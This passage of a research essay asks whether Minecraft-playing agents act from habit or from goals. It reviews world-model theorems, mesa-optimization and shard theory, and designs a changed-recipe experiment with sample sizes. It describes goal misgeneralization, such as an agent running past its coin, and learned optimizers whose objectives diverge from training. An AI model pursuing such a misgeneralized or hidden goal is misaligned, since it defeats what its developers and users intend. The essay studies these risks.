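Earlier work altered timing by making each decision last longer. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), an agent learned to collect whichever of 107 items the experimenters named. It had 1,500 steps in five minutes of play, or one decision every four ticks. An agent pressing attack at random would then need 15 lucky decisions in a row to break a log instead of 60, which raises its chance from 1 in 2<sup>60</sup> to about 1 in 33,000. The agent also had an attack action that lasted for a fixed time that depended on the tool it held. The experimenters chose those times to suit the normal game, so the action could fail on harder blocks however well the policy chose when to use it.

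NoActionWasted's system in the 2020 competition learned how many times to repeat each action. This helped because many Minecraft tasks require repeating the same action, but training also built the normal duration of each task into the network's outputs. The organisers retrained the system for Round 2, so we can't tell how well the old durations would have worked there.

Dreamer 4 doesn't raise the same problem, because it learned the timing that human players use. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded human play at the game's usual 20 frames a second, and tested it with the same mouse and keyboard controls as VPT. In 1,000 one-hour episodes, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Comparing these results with DreamerV3's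 can't measure the effect of block-breaking speed, because the two agents also had different controls, data and training.

Dreamer 4 gives some idea of how much experience a network needs to learn what the keys do. Its world model was trained on all of the recordings, but in one experiment it received the players' key presses for only some of them. With 10 hours of key presses, it made 53% of the possible improvement on one measure of how well it predicted the next frames, and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it made 85% and 100%. Another version received key presses only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, yet it could largely predict their effects in the Nether and the End, two regions that look very different. The keys did the same things there, so what the network had learned about them carried over to the new scenery.

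These figures are for learning the controls from scratch, which may be harder than noticing that two keys have been swapped. But if a network needs even a few minutes of experience to relearn its controls, a frozen policy with a memory of several seconds cannot do so. VPT also receives only the picture, with no list of the keys it has pressed, so it would have to work out from the movement of the scenery that "forward" now takes it backward.

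### Delay and tick rate

Changing the tick rate would make no difference to most of these agents, because the game waits for them to act. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), which describes a 2019 competition entry, says that each action in the MineRL environment moves the game on by one twentieth of a second. At 40 ticks a second, the agent would still see one picture and choose one action per tick, and nothing in its input would reveal the change.

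An experimenter can add delay even to a game that waits for the agent, by showing it old pictures. In *Auto MC-Reward*, the agent turns 15 degrees per step and sees 35 degrees to either side. Suppose each picture is four steps old, and the agent turns towards a tree until the tree appears in the middle of the picture. By then it has made four more turns and is facing 60 degrees past the tree, which is no longer in view. It may then turn back and overshoot again. A person who noticed the lag would turn in smaller steps and wait. A frozen policy could do this only if its training had included delays.

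An agent that swings past the tree in this way has lost a skill, which reveals very little about its goals. It would still be useful to know how quickly performance falls as the delay grows, because language models can take seconds to choose an action. EviCraft avoided the problem by pausing the game while the model ran. It is unclear whether anyone has measured how delay, forced repetition of actions or a changed tick rate affects a trained Minecraft agent.

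## What would robust or brittle behaviour imply about goal-seeking in AI?

Frozen policies have mostly failed when experimenters changed the rules of Minecraft-like games. These failures might seem to show that training only produces habits, so we needn't worry much about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and success by later agents might seem to show the opposite. Both conclusions depend on what a system must have learned to cope with change, a question that two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind partly answer.

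### What an agent must know to cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model represents which things affect which others, so an agent can use it to predict what happens when something is changed. Minecraft's technology tree is a simple example. Disabling the wooden pickaxe recipe stops a player from mining cobblestone and therefore from making a furnace, but disabling the furnace recipe doesn't stop anyone from making a wooden pickaxe.

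"Doing well" here means keeping regret low under every change in the set. Regret is the average reward of the best possible policy minus the agent's average reward. The set includes any change that fixes or shifts a variable regardless of the values of the others, such as making a recipe fail, and every random mixture of these changes, such as making a recipe fail in 30% of games.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed response would work everywhere. The agent's decision also must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. The agent may know which change is in force, but this doesn't weaken the result, because an agent that copes without this information could also cope with it by ignoring it.

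If an agent's regret is zero, an observer who knows the reward can reconstruct, from the agent's decisions alone, the causal model of everything that influences the reward, except in a few finely tuned environments. If regret is small, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for each change.

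### Betting on a furnace

Suppose a scripted player tries to make a wooden pickaxe, mine cobblestone and build a furnace. With the normal recipes it succeeds in 80% of games, and without a pickaxe it never succeeds. The agent being tested cannot affect the player. It predicts "furnace" or "no furnace" before each game and earns a point if it is right.

In one series of games, the experimenter keeps the normal recipes in a share q of games and disables the furnace recipe in the rest. The chance of a furnace is 0.8q, so the best answer changes from "no furnace" to "furnace" when q passes 0.625. In another series, the experimenter disables the pickaxe recipe in a share q of games and gives the player a finished furnace in the rest. The chance of a furnace is then 1 − q, so the best answer changes from "furnace" to "no furnace" when q passes 0.5. The agent knows q in both series.

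| What the agent has learned | Answers when the furnace recipe sometimes fails | Answers when the pickaxe recipe sometimes fails |
|---|---|---|
| A furnace requires a pickaxe | "Furnace" once q is above 0.625 | "No furnace" once q is above 0.5 |
| A furnace doesn't require a pickaxe | "Furnace" once q is above 0.625 | Always "furnace" |
| To say "furnace" out of habit | Always "furnace" | Always "furnace" |

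The mixtures at which the agent changes its answer reveal which part of the technology tree it has learned. An agent that thinks furnaces don't require pickaxes will earn 0.1 points per game when the pickaxe recipe fails 90% of the time, while the best policy earns 0.9. To have low regret under every mixture, an agent must learn that furnaces require pickaxes. Repeating this with other recipes would reveal the rest of the tree that leads to a furnace, but not what furnaces are for, because that doesn't affect the agent's reward.

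If we allow the agent a regret of 0.05, it might change its answer anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66 in the first series. The observer would then estimate the player's success rate at somewhere between 76% and 84%, instead of exactly 80%.

### Many goals under one set of rules

The furnace example uses a bet because the theorem assumes that an agent's actions don't change the parts of the world that determine its reward, and an ordinary Minecraft agent's actions do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions have such effects, including agents that see only part of their environment.

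*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals while the rules stay the same. The agent receives its goal as an input, and a goal can be a long sequence of steps. If the agent succeeds reasonably often compared with the best possible agent, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

For example, a block of gravel yields flint about 10% of the time. An experimenter could ask an agent to break 100 blocks and get either at most r pieces of flint or more than r, and make it commit to one of these at the start. A good agent will aim for "more than r" when r is small and switch at around r = 10, which shows that it has learned the 10%. The maximum error in an estimate of this kind is

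√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the goal, and δ is how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. The gravel goal has 201 steps, two for each block and one for the commitment. If the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent, the estimate is within about 3 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often would reveal the 10% equally well if it could pursue goals with 1,000 blocks. For goals that involve only the next step, no model is necessary.

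Adapting to new rules requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals under the old rules. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal in a fixed environment without its choices revealing which of two simultaneous features of the world causes the other. An agent that adapts to changes in those features has to know which one is the cause.

Their theorem requires a deterministic agent that sees everything, whereas VPT chooses actions at random and sees only what is in front of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, though the random agent has to succeed more than half as often as the best one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average across a set of tests, and shows that an agent with a partial view also needs memory that preserves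 the distinctions the tests depend on. An agent with VPT's six-second memory would therefore do badly on tests that depend on a recipe failure from a minute earlier.

### A world model is not a goal

The observer in the furnace example has to know that the agent is trying to answer correctly. If the agent were trying to be wrong, it would give the opposite answers, and the observer would reconstruct a false technology tree. These theorems assume the goal is known and derive the agent's model from it, so they can't show that an agent has a goal of its own, or which goal it has.

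The agent may also have a world model only in a weak sense. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use "world model" for many different things, and even a policy that only outputs actions can be seen as implicitly containing one. That is a much weaker claim than saying that the agent imagines a dirt pickaxe and then goes to dig dirt.

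No Minecraft agent is known to meet the conditions of either theorem. The frozen DreamerV3 lost far too much reward in the altered Crafter worlds to have low regret. VPT cannot be given a goal, so the 2025 theorem doesn't apply to it. Game-TARS follows instructions and succeeds at many short tasks, but the published tests cover neither altered rules nor long either-or goals. XENON relearns changed recipes, but it stores them in an explicit graph, so its model can be read directly without a theorem, and its designers supplied the goals.

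### Does training produce a general goal?

Researchers disagree about whether trained networks tend to develop general goals, and the theorems don't settle this.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded.

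Hubinger and colleagues' main analogy is evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants mostly follow heuristics that evolution selected, but human brains can also search for ways to reach goals. This lets people do things that evolution never selected for directly, such as building computers, and decide not to have children. A network could likewise learn to search because searching helps with its training task. They point out that researchers had already designed networks to plan, and that others had shown networks can learn optimization procedures.

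The 2025 theorem adds some support. If training on many goals forces an agent to learn how its world works, the agent already has much of what it needs to search. Richens and colleagues also cite reports of planning in networks that were not designed to plan.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope propose a different view, called shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as influences on decisions that are formed by rewarding events and activated in particular contexts. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to the meeting become stronger, and over time the person develops a "friendship shard" that affects their choices in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same idea to reinforcement-learning systems. On this view, a trained agent would have many separate influences instead of one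 objective that governs everything it does. The notes for Pope's 2023 appearance on the podcast AXRP present a choice between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

VPT looks more like the mishmash of separate tendencies. Adding its internal signal for a nearby tree made it punch the air, as we would expect if trees activate a tendency to chop. Its reward scheme also gave credit for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, so it had many chances to develop separate tendencies. But this is one small network, and the same scheme would also have rewarded an optimizer that valued all of those items.

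A changed recipe separates goals from habits better than it separates the two views, because a shard can be more than a reflex. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, to move around to find it, and to model where it might be. So an agent with a "pickaxe shard" could also go and dig dirt when planks stop working. The views differ more on whether the agent pursues the same outcome in every context, or whether seeing a tree is enough to make it chop wood it no longer needs.

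Using any behavioural test to decide this is also problematic, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. They also say that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective, and that the conditions under which training produces optimizers are very poorly understood. Shard theory's weakness is that it allows shards to be simple or sophisticated, and to compete or cooperate, so it is hard to name a Minecraft result that would refute it.

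### Should brittle game agents reassure us?

The case for reassurance is that if training reliably produced general goals, we would expect some sign of them in agents that have practised one game for millions of episodes. Instead, these agents fail when the coal is somewhere new or a block yields a different item. This is evidence against general goals in those particular agents. An agent that stalls at its first crafting table because tables now require diamonds will not overcome obstacles to reach a goal, at least in that world.

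Brittle behaviour is much weaker evidence about training in general. The theorems show that agents with low regret must have a world model, but not that agents with high regret lack one. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a good model and still fail because it plans badly. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. They could still recover an accurate model from each agent's choices because the agent did well on average.

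Narrow training, poor perception and short memory could also explain the failures, and a more capable system trained in many environments might not have these problems. SIMA 2, for example, did far better in Minecraft than its predecessor, although it had never trained on the game.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training tends to give highly capable systems general goals. Even if this is true, they might expect small game agents to be brittle with probability 0.8, compared with 0.95 if it is false. Seeing brittle game agents then lowers the 50% to about 46%. These figures are invented, but brittle agents should lower the estimate a lot only if we would have expected today's game agents to be robust were the hypothesis true.

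It also matters how an agent fails. The frozen DreamerV3 seems to have lost its ability to make progress, which is fairly harmless. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but ran past the coin, which is a case of goal misgeneralization. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which an agent trained to go through doors that are always red might later head for anything red. Both kinds of failure would lead to low scores in the changed game, but safety researchers worry about the second kind.

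### Should robust agents alarm us?

If a future agent copes with changed recipes, new physics and remapped keys, someone might argue that it must have a causal model of Minecraft, so it must have general goals, and so it is dangerous.

The first step holds only for what the tests cover. Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test. An agent that handles a thousand pickaxe recipes must know something about recipes, but it might not know what happens when water becomes deadly.

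Inferring a goal from a causal model is the weak step, because an agent could use the same model to work out how to get diamonds, how to avoid them, or how to help another player. The agents in the 2025 theorem take whatever goal they are given, as language-model planners do. Richens and colleagues also mention proposals to avoid the risks of agents by building passive systems that only predict. An accurate model without a goal is therefore possible, at least in principle.

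A robust agent would still be better at pursuing a bad goal if it had one, because it could adapt to many changes. Richens and colleagues also see a possible safety benefit. If capable agents must contain accurate world models, people could extract those models and use them to check the agents' plans. This is hard to scale because, by Nayebi's count, the number of test goals grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The experiment with 20 states involved 2,000 possible transitions. A heavily simplified Minecraft with a million states and ten actions would have 10 trillion, although most of them would be impossible and a clever method might skip them.

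Robust behaviour can also be evidence that an agent has the intended goal. If an agent still goes to the door when the doors are blue and the red objects are elsewhere, it probably wasn't seeking red things. Each change that separates the intended outcome from something that accompanied it in training rules out one wrong goal. But Nayebi's point about models applies to goals too, since tests can't distinguish between two goals that call for the same behaviour in all of them. An agent that gets its diamond under every recipe might still behave quite differently when other players stand between it and the ore.

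## Which tests have not been run, and how could a decisive one be designed?

The most informative test of habit in Minecraft would have a policy with fixed weights play from pixels under a changed recipe, but nobody appears to have published one. Several other combinations of change and test condition also seem untested, though recent work partly covers one of them.

In *GameWAM*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Minecraft recordings to predict both the coming frames and its own next actions. They then ran the same weights in VoxeLibre, a free game that imitates Minecraft but has its own artwork and slightly different mechanics, adapting only the link between the agent's outputs and the game's controls. The agent succeeded in 71 of 120 attempts (59%) at six short tasks, from 17 out of 20 at chopping a tree to 2 out of 20 at killing a cow. The paper doesn't compare these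 results with scores on the same six tasks in Minecraft, so it is hard to say how much performance the agent lost in VoxeLibre. Guo and colleagues also didn't test crafting, because the two games' menus differ too much.

EleutherAI, a research group, trained a simple agent to break wood in Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft, and then showed the agent's neural network screenshots. The network still favoured turning towards trees at night, when trees are brighter than their surroundings instead of darker. Because the test used still images, it doesn't show how the agent would have played.

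The table below sets the five kinds of change against the three test conditions.

| What changes | Frozen policy | Adaptation without retraining | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting recipes | None found in Minecraft; Tang and colleagues changed the cost of a table in Crafter | Yu and Lu (ADAM); Lee and colleagues (XENON) | None found in Minecraft; Tang and colleagues in Crafter |
| Appearance | Stanić and colleagues in Crafter; Guo and colleagues in VoxeLibre; EleutherAI on screenshots | None found | The MineRL competitions |
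| Starting biome | Cai and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues (neither gives scores by biome) | None found | None found |
| Physics, survival rules and yields | Tang and colleagues in Crafter; Goel and colleagues in a grid world | Tang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and OntoAct, all in Crafter | Tang and colleagues; Goel and colleagues |
| Effect and timing of actions | None found | None found | The MineRL competitions |

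One targeted search found no test of a frozen policy under changed recipes, but it could easily have missed a thesis or a blog post, so such a test may have been run.

Most of the filled cells in the frozen column come from Crafter or other simplified games. In Minecraft, researchers have tested frozen policies mainly in new scenery.

*Game-TARS* comes closest to filling the bottom row. ByteDance Seed found that its model sometimes pressed the usual key for an action "out of habit" when the prompt named a different one. It therefore altered the training data, for example by replacing the W key with X and stating in the prompt that X meant "move forward". It also multiplied recorded mouse movements by random factors, so the model had to work out the mouse's sensitivity from the effects of its earlier movements. A model trained this way might cope with swapped keys in Minecraft, but the published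 experiments don't isolate this. Success would also be weaker evidence of a goal, because the model has practised with swapped keys.

### What an experimenter can modify

The version of Minecraft matters a lot because, since version 1.13, players have been able to replace recipes with a data pack, a folder of text files that overrides the game's own. VPT's environment combines MineRL with MCP-Reborn, a package for modifying the game's code, and Baker and colleagues looked for training videos from around version 1.16. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024), which studies ways to steer frozen policies, uses version 1.16.5 of the same two tools. An experimenter could therefore make the wooden pickaxe require dirt by editing one entry in one file. MineRL generates a new world for every episode, so it would probably be easiest to edit the game's built-in copy of the file.

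Several of the other empty cells would also be easy to fill in this version. Data packs control what each block drops, so trees could drop something other than logs. Resource packs, which players use to change the game's artwork, can redraw any block or item. A short program between the agent and the game can swap keys or add delay without any change to Minecraft. EleutherAI used a program like this, only a few lines long, to hold down the digging button for its agent. The time it takes to break a block is harder to change because it is part of the game's code.

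MineDojo is less suitable because it runs version 1.11, which predates data packs, and its agents craft with a single command. Users can choose the starting biome, weather, creatures and items, but the interface has no setting for recipes. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2025), in *Craftium*, criticise both MineDojo and MineRL for restricting users to preset options. This is a fair criticism of MineRL's interface, but users can get round the restriction by replacing game files.

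Their alternative, Craftium, is built on Luanti, the game engine formerly called Minetest. Short scripts in the Lua programming language define its worlds and can delete a recipe and register a new one. Malagón and colleagues measured Craftium running about 2,670 more steps per second than MineDojo on the same machine, and more than 12,000 steps per second with several copies running in parallel.

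But VPT has never played a Luanti game. If it failed there, the unfamiliar artwork and menus could easily be the reason. Guo and colleagues got their agent to work in VoxeLibre only by avoiding menus, which a recipe test would need. Craftium is more useful for training new agents, for example to find out how many different recipes an agent must practise before it can handle one it has never seen. The agents would first have to learn to craft, which may be the hard part. In Malagón and colleagues' published examples, agents trained with a standard learning algorithm chopped about six trees per episode but reached only the second of five rounds against spiders.

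Plancraft could be an easy way to screen agents before a full experiment. Dagan and colleagues rebuilt the crafting screen in Python, matching the real one pixel for pixel, so testing a changed recipe doesn't require Minecraft. But Plancraft has no world where an agent could dig for dirt, so it can test only whether the agent picks the right items from those it already has.

### Four versions of the game

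VPT is the best agent to start with. Baker and colleagues released its weights and environment, and it makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, so a drop in its success rate would be easy to see. Each episode would last the ordinary ten minutes and start in a new world with an empty inventory. The experiment would run these episodes under four conditions.

| Arm | What a wooden pickaxe takes | What VPT sees |
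|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 planks and 2 sticks | The usual game |
| Repainted | 3 planks and 2 sticks | Planks in the inventory and menus look like dirt, and dirt looks like planks |
| Dirt, shown | 3 dirt and 2 sticks | The recipe book displays the dirt recipe |
| Dirt, hidden | 3 dirt and 2 sticks | The recipe book has no entry for the pickaxe |

The Repainted arm controls for unfamiliar images. Its pickaxe recipe looks identical on screen to the one in the "Dirt, shown" arm, but VPT's usual steps still work. It is a harsh control because every plank VPT makes will look like dirt, whereas the inventory looks normal in the dirt arms.

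The "Dirt, hidden" arm measures how often VPT makes the pickaxe without being told how. Minecraft's recipe book lists only the recipes a player has unlocked, and getting sticks normally unlocks the one for the wooden pickaxe. Another small file controls the unlocking, so the experimenter can remove the entry from the book without disabling the recipe.

In all four arms, the experimenter should delete any dirt in the inventory when VPT first opens the crafting table, so that a habitual click on the pickaxe can't succeed by luck. Each world should appear once in every arm, so that differences in terrain even out. Every arm should use the display settings VPT trained with, a 70-degree field of view and a GUI scale of 2.

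The "Dirt, shown" arm is informative only if the recipe appears on VPT's screen. If VPT crafts only by dragging items into the grid, the new recipe will never appear, and the two dirt arms will be nearly the same. The experimenter should record which episodes showed the recipe and report those separately.

### What to count

The environment already logs the inventory, the game's own statistics and whether a menu is open. Three measures would be enough.

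The number of repeated failed crafts shows how long VPT persists with the old method. Planks and sticks leave the inventory when VPT arranges them at the table and return when it closes the menu, so each failed attempt should appear in the log. Recording the contents of the grid as well would be safer.

Recipes that require new materials are the most useful for telling a goal from a habit. After VPT's first failed craft, the experimenter would count how much dirt it digs in the next minute and check whether it then returns to the crafting table.

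The items to track are the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes and the diamond. The experimenter should use the game's crafting statistics, not the inventory, to check whether the agent made the wooden pickaxe, because of the phantom items that Dharna and colleagues describe.

VPT may collect dirt without having used the recipe, because it often digs down to reach stone after making a wooden pickaxe. If it keeps digging after a failed craft as though it had the pickaxe, it will collect dirt, and may later click on the pickaxe and get one. This could happen more often when the recipe book has an entry to click on, so a higher rate of pickaxes in the "Dirt, shown" arm isn't enough to show that VPT used the recipe. An agent that read the recipe should also start digging sooner than VPT does in the "Dirt, hidden" arm, and return to the table once it has about three blocks. Repeating the experiment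 with wheat seeds would be a useful check, since players get them by breaking grass, not by digging down.

### What the results would mean

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Repainted is close to Normal. VPT digs dirt sooner when the recipe is shown than when it is hidden, and makes the pickaxe. | VPT can use a new rule to get a pickaxe by other means. |
| Repainted is close to Normal. In both dirt arms, VPT keeps placing planks or moves on without a pickaxe, and digs no extra dirt. | VPT is acting from habit, or it cannot read recipes. |
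| VPT digs extra dirt when the recipe is shown but rarely makes the pickaxe. | VPT responds to the new rule but lacks the memory or skill to finish. |
| VPT makes the pickaxe equally often in both dirt arms. | Luck or routine digging explains the successes. |
| Repainted falls about as far as "Dirt, shown". | Strange pictures may explain both failures, and the test says little about goals. |

VPT will probably keep placing planks, given its long practice, low-resolution view and short memory. As the odds calculation for the dirt pickaxe showed, such a failure should change our beliefs much less than a success would.

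A short test would make that failure easier to interpret. The experimenter could put VPT at a crafting table with three dirt, two sticks and the new recipe in the book, and see whether it makes the pickaxe. If it does, poor crafting skill is a less likely explanation for a failure to gather dirt in the main experiment. If it doesn't, the "Dirt, shown" arm was too difficult to reveal much about goals.

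To test whether VPT pursues the diamond as well as the pickaxe, an experimenter would have to change a rule so that the pickaxe no longer helped it get the diamond. The result would still be hard to interpret, because VPT's training rewarded it for getting pickaxes whether or not they led to diamonds.

### How many episodes

To compare a success rate of p<sub>1</sub> in one arm with p<sub>2</sub> in another, a standard formula gives the number of episodes needed in each arm:

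n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall in iron pickaxes from 80% to 60%, p is 0.7 and n comes to 82. Jucys and colleagues report that an episode takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time, which gives the following total processor times.

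| Fall to detect | Episodes per arm | Processor time per arm | Processor time for four arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe, 80% to 60% | 82 | 21 hours | 82 hours |
| Diamond, 20% to 10% | 199 | 50 hours | 199 hours |
| Diamond pickaxe, 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 580 hours | about 2,300 hours (97 days) |

The diamond pickaxe is a poor measure because testing it takes 28 times the resources of testing the iron pickaxe, and the experimenter would still be comparing only about 46 successes with 23.

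The 82 episodes are enough for one comparison, but the experiment would compare three altered arms with the normal one. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could reach nearly 15%. Dividing the 5% by three keeps the overall chance within 5% but raises the requirement to 109 episodes per arm, or 109 processor hours in total. A single machine with 16 processors could run them overnight.

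If VPT never works out the dirt recipe, its iron pickaxe rate will fall from 80% to near zero, and about ten episodes per arm would probably be enough to show this drop. Subtler comparisons need more episodes. For example, if VPT dug dirt soon after a failed craft at hypothetical rates of 30% of episodes with the recipe hidden and 50% with it shown, detecting the difference would take 93 episodes per arm.

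The Repainted arm also needs the larger number of episodes, because the argument depends on its result being close to normal. With 109 episodes in each arm and a success rate of 80% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 11 percentage points either way. With ten episodes per arm, it would be about 35 points either way, far too wide to rule out a perception problem.

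Running more episodes would not show how separately trained copies of VPT behave. Baker and colleagues trained each of their models only once, and the reinforcement learning alone took over 230,000 hours of game time, so few groups could afford to train a second copy. Testing other published agents is much cheaper.

### Agents that can be given a different goal

Jucys and colleagues note that SIMA 1 is not openly available. STEVE-1 is public, so many other groups have been able to test it or use it as a controller. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) introduces a vision-language model that plays with keyboard and mouse, and its developers appear to have released the weights. OpenHA's developers describe their models as open-source. *GROOT-2* (2024) presents an agent that follows several kinds of instruction and uses the same mouse and keyboard controls as VPT. It is unclear whether outsiders can download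 this agent, Game-TARS, Dreamer 4 or GameWAM.

Published scores are a poor guide to which of these agents craft well enough for the test. *JARVIS-VLA* reports average success rates on crafting tasks of 55% for the reinforcement-learning version of VPT and 57% for STEVE-1. In the Game-TARS comparison, the same two agents completed only 1% and 3% of tasks in menus. The tasks and starting conditions differed, so an experimenter has to measure each agent's baseline in the unmodified game instead of taking it from a paper.

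GameWAM would be an interesting candidate if its weights are available. In one recorded episode, it misplaced an item while making a dispenser, noticed the wrong arrangement in the grid, and corrected it. Guo and colleagues chose this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the agent recovers. But an agent that can notice a wrong arrangement has part of what it would need to notice a failed recipe.

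Agents that follow instructions allow an experiment that VPT doesn't, in which the experimenter changes only the agent's goal and keeps the world and its rules the same. For example, the agent could start on grass beside a crafting table, holding planks and sticks, with two minutes to act. The experimenter asks for either a wooden pickaxe or a wooden sword, which takes two planks and a stick. In half of the episodes, the pickaxe recipe is changed to require dirt.

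| Instruction | Pickaxe takes planks | Pickaxe takes dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Make a wooden pickaxe | Use the planks | Dig dirt |
| Make a wooden sword | Use the planks | Use the planks |

An agent that uses the new rule to serve its instruction should dig dirt in only one of the four cells. An agent that digs whenever it stands on grass will dig in all four, and one that digs because it has seen a picture of dirt should dig under both instructions. To test the picture's effect fairly, the experimenter would have to show the dirt recipe on the screen in the sword episodes too. If the agent digs in 40% of episodes in the cell where dirt serves the instruction and 10% in the others, about 45 episodes per cell would be enough to detect the difference.

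Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4 on 20 tasks, including mining logs, crafting a wooden pickaxe and using one. Collecting dirt was not among them, so if the agent dug some while its task was to craft the pickaxe, it would have chosen that step without being asked. If it dug none, the result would be hard to interpret, because the agent may never have learned to collect dirt on purpose.

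Steering methods such as the one in *Preference Goal Tuning* leave the policy's weights unchanged and adjust the internal description of the goal it receives. An experimenter using one would have to do the tuning in the normal game, because tuning under the dirt recipe could teach the agent to dig, and the result would no longer show what the frozen policy does by itself.

Game-TARS could help to separate forgetting from habit. It keeps recent pictures in its context, and when they no longer fit, it keeps only the short notes it wrote along the way. These notes can cover more than 2,000 steps, or well over a minute of play. An experimenter could run the dirt test with the notes and again with them deleted. If Game-TARS finds the dirt only when it has its notes, a lack of memory would be a plausible explanation for VPT's failure too. If it goes back to planks even with a note that planks had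 just failed, a lack of memory would be a much less likely explanation.
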